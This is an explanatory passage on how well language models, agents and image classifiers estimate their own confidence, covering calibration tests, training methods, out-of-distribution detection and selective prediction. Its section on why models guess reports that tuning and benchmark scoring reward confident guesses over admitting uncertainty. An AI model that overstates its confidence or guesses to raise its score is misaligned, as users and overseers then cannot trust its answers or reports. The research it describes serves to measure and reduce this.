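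Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real chance, which is the sum, over the ages in the range, of the chance of reaching that age and dying at it. Suppose an 80-year-old has a 6% chance of dying at 80, a 7% chance of dying at 81 after reaching that age, and an 8% chance at 82. A guess of 81, with a margin of one year, is right with probability

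0.06 + 0.94 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08 = 0.20

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their real chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. The real chance rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. If confidence followed a straight line between the two margins, it would match the real chance at about 66%, and be too high below that and too low above it. People show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

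On LifeEval, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Both groups guessed about equally well, so the difference in ECE came almost entirely from their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 was the worst calibrated, with an average confidence of 80% when its real chance of being right was 53%.

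If hospital B checks a model's confidence only on routine questions, the model may seem cautious but turn out to be overconfident on difficult ones. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would not fix this, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

### What instruction tuning does to confidence

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests, using example conversations and people's preferences between answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It uses token probabilities and calculates ECE over all four options, not just the chosen one.

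Tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised average ECE from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the chat format, which marks who wrote each message, raised ECE further to 0.220. With both changes, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma 3. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that one cause is the scoring models used in tuning, which tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct.

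The researchers then asked the tuned models how confident they were in an answer that appeared either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's message, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a scale of words. The paper's summary gives the effect as "up to 26%", but this is an average over six models for the scale of words, where the gap for individual models ranged from 2.5 to 46 points. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed gaps of 8 to 22 points, depending on the method.

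The researchers, not the models, supplied the answers in this experiment. They inserted each of the four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. The gap therefore shows that a model's confidence depends on where an answer appears in the conversation. The gap was smaller, averaging about 8 to 20 points, in three further tests, which included arithmetic problems and questions without listed options.

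Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking the model how confident it is. This change needs no extra resources and lowered ECE. But when most of the answers are wrong and the model is overconfident, almost anything that lowers confidence will lower ECE. The researchers found that the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so the change may do little to help users spot errors.

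It also left the models overconfident. Only one of four options can be right, so the confidence in all four should add up to 100%. The average totals were between 198% and 315% for the model's "own" answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for all the options' probabilities at once and rescaling them to add up to 100%. Their method is a good choice for developers who need a confidence for a multiple-choice answer.

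### Training a model to state its confidence

Temperature scaling has the same weakness in language models as in image classifiers: Jin and colleagues note that a temperature fitted on one set of questions often does not suit another. Developers can instead train the model to state a better confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to state its confidence twice, once before it starts reasoning and once after it has answered. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Each attempt can earn these rewards for its confidence:

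reward before reasoning = 1 − (confidence − share of all attempts that were right)²

reward after answering = 1 − (confidence − c)², where c is 1 if this attempt was right and 0 if not

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three of four attempts. Before reasoning, the best confidence is 0.75 for every attempt, because the model has not yet done the reasoning that could go wrong. After answering, the best confidence is 1 for the three right answers and 0 for the wrong one. If the model gives a confidence of 0.9 after the wrong answer, its reward is 0.19, and if it gives 0.2, its reward is 0.96. Each right answer also adds one point, because otherwise a model could get rewards by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

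Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems, then tested them on other subjects without further training. The table gives results for the larger model, using the confidence it stated after answering. The comparison model received rewards for right answers but not for its confidence.

| Test | Accuracy with CALIBER (%) | ECE, comparison model | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
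|---|---|---|---|---|
| New maths problems | 81.7 | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 58.0 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 57.0 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 4.9 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

The maths result is slightly overstated because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose which saved version of each model to report. They did not use the other three tests for this choice, so they are better evidence of transfer. The improvement carried over well to science and trivia. On SimpleQA, where the model was almost always wrong, its confidence was about 40 points too high, and a rival method that produces a single confidence estimate did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.374.

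Giving each confidence the right target seems to matter most on unfamiliar subjects. Swapping the two targets raised the larger model's ECE on the science questions from 0.025 to 0.143.

The smaller model's ECE on the science questions was 0.093, but its AUROC was 0.585, so its confidence was of little use for identifying wrong answers.

### Why models guess

A model that could recognise its own doubtful answers might still give them. In OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training and testing reward guessing. Some false answers originate in the first stage of training, because facts such as an obscure person's birthday cannot be inferred from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

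Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 8 right and 32 wrong, and scores 68. Developers who choose models by this score will choose the second one.

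Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and grading accordingly. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns zero. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Under this rule, the model that declined 40 questions still scores 60, while the one that guessed scores 68 − 32 × 3 = −28. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

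The rule helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Suppose t is 0.85, so that the penalty for an error is 5.7 points, and a model is 88% confident in answers that are right 79% of the time. It will answer and lose an average of about 0.4 points per answer. Repeated losses in training would push the model to become less confident or to decline to answer.

The results from Finlay and colleagues fit this account. When they trained the larger model with a reward only for right answers, its ECE on the science questions rose from 0.248 to 0.400. However, they gave the model no reward for declining to answer, so the experiment did not test the proposed rule.

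### What AA-Omniscience counts

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with its AA-Omniscience test. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. Suppose model P answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 150 wrong and declines 150. Its rate is 150/300, or 50%. Model Q answers 300 correctly, gets 200 wrong and declines 500, so its rate is 200/700, or 29%. Q has the lower rate even though it gives more wrong answers, and 40% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 18% for P. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as correct, and a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. A hospital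 choosing between models would need to know their accuracy as well as their hallucination rates.

### Agents that act on their answers

Mistaken confidence can do more harm when a model acts on its own answers. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a customer database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. They used GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web searches and files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. An earlier audit had found errors in τ-bench, so they used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that passed. Each agent attempted every task five times.

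To measure robustness, they changed the conditions and compared success rates:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / ordinary accuracy, 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The researchers made tools fail, changed the format of data and tools, and reworded the request without changing its meaning.

The predictability measures use each agent's answer, after every task, to how confident it was that it had succeeded. They are 1 − ECE, the AUROC for separating successes from failures, and 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Only the last of these enters the overall reliability score, which averages predictability, robustness and consistency. Consistency covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources. Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed,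 so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while reliability improved only slightly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, now includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability improved much more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% and a reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.89 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. The researchers had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8.

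The gap between the two trends is partly due to the reliability score, which is high even for agents that often fail and so has little room to rise. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and if it predicts that it will fail, it is also well calibrated. One agent succeeded on only 28% of tasks and still scored 0.76 for reliability.

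Most agents succeeded almost as often when tools failed, but they lost between 4% and 24% of their successes when the request was reworded. The most accurate agent, at 80%, had an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. No agent had an AUROC above 0.75. Calibration has improved in recent models, but AUROC has mostly got worse on GAIA, and a person who wants to check only the doubtful cases needs a good AUROC.

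In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they could be wrong. Agents would be fully reliable in three years if the present trend continued in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Unpredictable failures might also stop mattering if they became rare enough. For agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, the three estimate that this would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

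## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Out-of-distribution detection instead estimates whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ:

accept x as familiar if S(x) ≥ λ, and raise an alarm otherwise

Most research on the subject concerns semantic shift, as with the patient at hospital B whose collapsed lung fits neither "healthy" nor "pneumonia".

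Error detection looks for wrong answers, wherever the input came from. A model trained on X-rays from hospital A may misread a familiar but blurred image from that hospital and correctly read an unfamiliar, pale one from hospital B. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also separates out-of-distribution detection from anomaly detection, which usually learns from normal examples without class labels. An anomaly can come from the training source, such as an extra rib in a patient at hospital A.

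Drift monitoring compares whole batches of inputs. If the share of bedside X-rays at hospital A rises from 50% to 80%, each image is still familiar, but the batch has changed. But drift monitoring can miss a few unfamiliar images in a batch.

### Scores from a trained classifier

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its own answer:

S(x) = max over classes k of p_k

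The energy score, which dates from 2020, uses the class scores z_k before softmax. In the form where a higher value means more familiar, it is

S(x) = log(sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k)

The class scores of 4, 1 and 0 in the temperature scaling example have a maximum probability of 0.94 and an energy score of 4.07. Subtracting 3 from each class score gives 1, −2 and −3. The maximum probability stays at 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but the energy score falls to 1.07. The energy score can therefore help detect unfamiliar images if they produce weaker signals inside the network. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that they often do. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC for ranking familiar images above those from six unfamiliar datasets was 0.934 for the maximum probability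 and 0.945 for the energy score.

The Mahalanobis distance uses features, the internal values that reach the network's last layer. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. The score is minus the distance to the nearest class:

S(x) = −min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

where e(x) is the row of features for x. Suppose a class has average features (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and the two vary independently. An input with features (2, 0) has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, and one with (0, 2) has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. Both are two units from the average, but the second lies in a direction in which familiar images rarely vary.

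### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. Developers collect images from outside the known classes and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on those images:

loss = average loss on familiar images + α × average loss on outliers, with equal probabilities as the target

With two classes, an outlier adds α × 0.69 to the loss if the network gives 50% to each class, and α × 2.31 if it gives 99% to one. The texture pictures in the calibration experiments had the same target, but they affected only a temperature, while these outliers change the whole network.

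In tests by Wang and colleagues, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the maximum probability on CIFAR-10 from 0.934 to 0.986. On a set of harder benchmarks with larger images, it lowered the average from 0.827 with standard training to 0.789 when the outliers were pictures of places, and to 0.715 when they were 15 million general web pictures. The pictures of places did help slightly when the unfamiliar images came from new ImageNet classes. The researchers attribute the strong CIFAR-10 results largely to outliers that resembled the test images, and found it hard to collect outliers that cover everything a large-scale model might receive.

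Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy on shifted images that the model should handle. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with and without it, then tested both versions on covariate-shifted images of familiar classes, such as damaged pictures. Accuracy was more than 10% lower with outlier exposure. A hospital that used outlier exposure to catch unknown diseases might therefore get worse diagnoses on images from a new scanner.

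### Generative models

A generative model learns how probable each input is under the training data, p(x), so a low p(x) might seem a natural alarm. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) recounts a 2019 finding that such models can give unfamiliar datasets higher probabilities than the data they trained on. Li and colleagues explain why even a perfect model of familiar data can be a poor detector. Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

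p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

The best test for an unfamiliar input compares how probable it is among unfamiliar data with how probable it is among familiar data, and a generative model estimates only the second. In one example, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data gives −1.5 and 1.5 the same probability, although 1.5 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model centred far below 0 fits the familiar data badly, but it ranks larger numbers as less familiar, and its AUROC is 0.92.

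The probability also depends on details that may not matter. If half of the training images show 1,000 breeds of dog and the other half show ten breeds of cat, a model of breeds gives each dog breed one-hundredth the probability of each cat breed. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did badly at detecting that pictures of textures were unlike its training data, and could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them.

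### FPR95 and the current results

FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Suppose a hospital sets the threshold so that 950 of 1,000 familiar X-rays pass. If 130 of 200 X-rays showing unknown diseases also pass, FPR95 is 65%. Lower is better, but even a detector with a low FPR95 raises false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, and these can outnumber the true alarms when unknown diseases are rare. *ICONIC-444* (2026) recommends that researchers report FPR99 as well. FPR99 needs a large test set, because with 1,000 familiar images the ten lowest scores determine its threshold.

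Near test sets contain classes that resemble the known ones, such as a species related to one in the training data. Far test sets contain very different ones, such as close-ups of fabric. Near sets are usually harder. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that detection using the maximum probability of an ImageNet vision transformer had an FPR95 of 82% on near sets and 52% on far ones. With a ResNet-50, the FPR95 was 66% on near sets and 51% on far ones. A CLIP-based detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 61% of the images in NINCO, a near set, and 18% of pictures of textures.

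*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a harder near set from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. A recent relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images left 2,597 without a class. Annotators checked these with reverse image searches and other evidence, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One, labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet, shows a fish called a Denison barb. Because the pictures came from ImageNet, a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style. The table gives results for EVA02-L, a large image classifier, with the best of 21 detectors on each set.

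| Unfamiliar images | Type | FPR95 (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | far | 1.2 | 0.998 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | far | 5.8 | 0.988 |
| Textures | far | 21.2 | 0.941 |
| NINCO | near | 16.9 | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1 | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | near | 65.0 | 0.842 |

These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because a developer has to choose one detector before knowing which unfamiliar images will arrive. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that SSB's "unseen" classes come from. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, even the best of eight classifiers let 64.4% of the unfamiliar images pass as familiar.

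Some reported gains disappear on new datasets. Researchers often set up a detector using a few unfamiliar images, then test it on other images from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared this procedure with setting up the detector on some datasets and testing it on another. On ImageNet, a linear detector that used the network's features had an AUROC of 0.989 under the usual procedure and 0.917 on a new dataset. Their own score, which needs no unfamiliar images, reached 0.891. On CIFAR-100, the linear detector fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below their score's 0.808. The linear detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate results in this way.

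A flawed test can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector meant to flag office memos among other documents. But memos were one of the classes in the training data, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. When the model was retrained without them, the AUROC was 0.911.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to detection

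*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether more accurate classifiers also detect unfamiliar inputs better, as researchers have often assumed. The study used 56 networks that share one design, ResNet-50, and one training set, ImageNet, but were trained in different ways. It ran 21 detectors on each network, using eight unfamiliar datasets that ranged from images similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

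Across all results, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection AUROC was 0.04, practically zero. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that, detection declined slightly, with a correlation of −0.08. The table shows four of the networks, with figures from the study's supplement, *One Model, Many Behaviors*, averaged over all detectors and datasets.

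| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Detection AUROC | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 0.891 | 42 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 0.897 | 41 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 0.797 | 59 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 0.743 | 63 |

CutMix pastes part of one training image onto another and mixes their labels. TorchVision 2 combines CutMix with several other techniques, including label smoothing. Such methods compress the network's features and narrow the range of its highest class scores, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. Label smoothing helped calibration under shift in tests by Roschewitz and colleagues. However, Krumpl and colleagues did not isolate label smoothing's effect on detection, and calibration error was only weakly related to detection, so a developer who uses label smoothing to improve calibration should check detection separately.

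The best detector also depends on the network. The combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the detector alone (7%) or the network alone (10%). The type of unfamiliar data explained 34%. Detectors that rely on unusually strong internal values did well on the original ResNet-50, where researchers usually develop and test them, but often did much worse on networks trained in other ways. Detectors based on distances or on statistics from several layers were more consistent. An average over 21 detectors gives little information about the best one for a particular network, so Krumpl and colleagues recommend testing the network and detector together.

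### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve the problem as long as they come from a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart.
2. It may therefore never learn the features that would distinguish a new class from the known ones.
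3. A distance between features shows whether an input produces unusual features, and low confidence shows whether the classifier is torn between known classes.
4. An unfamiliar input can have ordinary features and a confident answer, while a familiar one can have neither.
5. Even if useful features are present, which ones they are depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which developers don't have.

They support step 2 with a small network that sorts pictures into airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, because its training never required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

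For larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. On difficult near sets, the oracle still could not fully separate the two groups. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier or one that reads earlier layers might do better. However, in *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict properties of materials, linear and nonlinear oracles gave nearly the same results. On three of its five tasks, the linear oracle's AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance level, so the features contained nothing useful to a detector. On the other two it was about 0.60, and the detectors averaged about 0.52.

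The evidence for step 5 comes from experiments that reduced the features to the combinations that vary most. When Li and colleagues chose the number of combinations that worked best for each unfamiliar set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the choice did not transfer between sets. With one vision transformer, the 32 combinations that best detected new ImageNet classes made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals. Lee and Kang's results fit this pattern, as do Balachandran's. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier with access to both familiar and unfamiliar data separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it.

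Confidence can be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, as expected from step 4. Networks tend to be unsure about ImageNet photographs that show several objects, even though these are familiar, and the AUROC for separating them from new classes was only about 0.6. Networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, the average FPR95 of the maximum probability was 66.5%.

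The language example is less convincing. A model trained on MultiNLI classified at least 95% of the sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, as similar to its training data. But SNLI uses the same three labels on sentences from image captions, so a model that labels these pairs correctly doesn't need to flag them.

### Replies to the argument

Larger models trained on more varied data are better at detecting new classes, and one explanation is that they may learn more features, including some that separate those classes. On new ImageNet classes, the FPR95 of the energy score was 78% for a ResNet-50 and 47% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet images. The larger network therefore still accepted almost half of the unfamiliar images, and even the oracle had an error of more than 5% on its features. Some of the gain in large models also comes from having trained on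 similar images. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply, with little change in accuracy, when the earlier training data included the collection from which the "new" classes came.

Ensembles are another common suggestion, but they rely on disagreement between networks, which shrinks as the training data grow. Li and colleagues varied the number of images used to train a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty about its weights. With more images, the uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, approaching that of a single network. If hospital A trained ten networks on millions of X-rays, they might all give a collapsed lung the same label, whether "healthy" or "pneumonia". An ensemble may still help a hospital with only a few thousand images.

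Developers could also add an "anything else" class and fill it with outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It detected bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Hybrid scores combine features with confidence, in the hope that one detects what the other misses. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the maximum probability improved detection of textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets. A hybrid score cannot distinguish a collapsed lung from a healthy one if both produce the same features, because the last layer calculates confidence from those features.

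The strongest reply is that users care more about errors than novelty. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift in research from detecting new classes to detecting inputs that a model gets wrong. On this view, a detector makes no error by accepting a pale X-ray from hospital B if the classifier reads it correctly. The results from Krumpl and colleagues show that detecting novelty and detecting errors call for different scores. The table gives AUROCs across their 56 networks.

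| Score | Right from wrong answers, familiar images | Rightly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones | Wrongly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM (statistics from several layers) | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The maximum probability is good for finding errors but does not reliably distinguish difficult familiar images from unfamiliar ones. GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the network classified the familiar ones correctly, but it is no better than guessing at finding errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also reports that methods tuned to detect novelty generally do worse at finding errors.

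If hospital B sends both doubtful and unfamiliar X-rays to a radiologist, confusing the two does little harm, and the maximum probability is a sensible default score. But that does not make the score reliable for unknown diseases such as a collapsed lung, where every answer is wrong and the classifier may be confident in all of them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) criticises evaluations that treat familiar and unfamiliar data separately. A hospital needs to know how many wrong answers on both kinds of X-ray would go unreviewed.

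### When detection can be learned at all

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study what a detector can learn from familiar examples alone, whatever the network or score. Its risk is

risk = (1 − α) × share of familiar inputs rejected + α × share of unfamiliar inputs accepted

where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. Detection is learnable if, with enough familiar examples, the detector's risk almost certainly comes as close as required to the lowest possible. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two versions. In uniform learning, developers can state in advance how many examples are enough. In non-uniform learning, the number is always finite but depends on the data, so nobody can fix it beforehand.

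A lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable in either sense. A finite set of examples cannot determine the boundary between the two groups, because infinitely many boundaries fit it. Detection becomes learnable if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates the groups. The detector can then accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example, because no unfamiliar input can be that close.

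Suppose inputs are single numbers, τ is 1, and the training examples are 2, 3.5 and 5. The detector accepts everything from 1 to 6 and rejects 8. If 8 is in fact familiar, further examples would correct the mistake. If all familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, a fixed number of examples can cover it, and learning is uniform. Detection is also learnable if either group's probabilities change smoothly from one input to the next. Once inputs have two or more dimensions, knowing only that the familiar region is convex, with no dents or holes, is not enough to make detection learnable.

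These results soften the mostly negative earlier theory, but they do not refute Li and colleagues. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs and cats overlapped, so there was no gap to use. A gap may well exist between the original images, but covering a space of 150,528 pixel values would take an impossible number of images. Hospital A also cannot measure the gap between the diseases it has seen and those it has not.

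### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet

The definitions so far assume a list of training classes. Lin and colleagues argue that this assumption makes little sense for vision-language models, which learn from enormous collections of captioned images. These models have no fixed list of categories, and most developers do not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether an object is absent from it.

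They propose to call an object unfamiliar if training is likely to have covered it poorly, either because it is marginal to the scene or because it appears in an unusual form. A cup at the edge of a street photograph might qualify, even though cups are common. To find such cases, they use models like CLIP to score how strongly an image and a description belong together. The score stands in for

log [p(image, description) / (p(image) × p(description))]

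which is 0 if the two occur together only as often as chance would predict. Pairs that several models score as unfamiliar count as hard cases, and those on which the models disagree count as simple ones. People then check the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and the ten models tested did notably worse on them than on ordinary cases. Part of that drop is built in, because the researchers chose cases that similar models already found difficult. OODBench is therefore better evidence of where these models fail than of whether the cases are truly new to them.

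For a model like CLIP, "unfamiliar" can also mean absent from the list of class names that the user supplies. The model may have trained on many pictures of Denison barbs, but the fish is still unfamiliar to a classifier whose 1,000 names do not include it. One method, NegLabel, adds names that are not on the list and calculates

S(x) = F / (F + N)

where F is the image's total similarity to the listed names and N its total similarity to the added ones. If F is 3 and N is 1, the score is 0.75. If someone then adds "Denison barb", with a similarity of 9, the score for a picture of the fish drops to 3/13 = 0.23.

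The choice of added names made a large difference in the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues. For the model SigLIP2-g, FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 71.8% without added names, 68.9% with 5,000 names from a dictionary, and 51.3% with names that a language model had suggested as close relatives of each class. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it was 6.0%. The features of this model were therefore good enough, contrary to step 2 of Li and colleagues' argument. The result does support step 5, because nobody has the correct names in advance. A hospital could list the known chest diseases, but the list would not help with a new one.

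For language models, a method that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes compares a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one job:

S(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_original(x)

Suppose hospital A fine-tunes a model on X-ray reports. A new report with an unusual phrase might have a log probability of −60 under the original model and −40 under the fine-tuned one, for a score of 20. A recipe might have −70 and −90, for a score of −20. The phrase makes the report improbable under both models, so its effect on the score largely cancels out. This score is close to the ratio that Li and colleagues say detection requires, with the original model as a rough substitute for a model of unfamiliar text. A low score means the text does not resemble hospital A's reports. The original model may have trained on thousands of similar recipes,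 so the score does not show whether it would answer a question about one correctly.

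## Withholding an answer when the model is unsure

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold, and a person decides the remaining cases. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

In the earlier example, hospital A's classifier made 100 errors on 1,000 X-rays, and 70 of those errors were among the 200 X-rays it was least sure about. Withholding answers on those 200 reduces coverage, the share of cases answered, to 80% and lowers the error rate on answered cases from 10% to 30/800, or 3.75%.

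### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold gives a coverage and a risk, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* summarizes the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* cites a 2017 result in which an ImageNet network answered on only 60% of images and had the right class among its top five guesses for 98% of those.

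The area under the risk-coverage curve may not reflect the risk at the coverage levels a hospital would use, so *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

The curve is best when the model gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one. With this perfect ordering, a model that is 90% accurate makes no errors until coverage passes 90%. At 95% coverage of 1,000 questions, 50 of its 950 answers are wrong, or 5.3%. In the example above, perfect ordering would have left no errors at 80% coverage, while withholding 200 answers at random would have left the error rate at about 10%.

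In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) attribute the gap between real curves and this ideal to ambiguous cases, weak models, poorly ordered confidence scores, small samples, imperfect training and distribution shift. Calibration does little to close the gap, because the model still withholds the same cases if the correction keeps its scores in the same order. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered calibration error but hardly changed the gap. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging changes which cases have the lowest confidence.

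Language models show the same pattern. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, adjusted token probabilities to match how often two answers to the same question agreed. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, average ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069, but the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones changed little, from 0.655 to 0.647. A score learned from the models' internal values had an AUROC of 0.708. Withholding answers based on a score of this kind made the remaining answers more accurate than withholding based on token probabilities or stated confidence.

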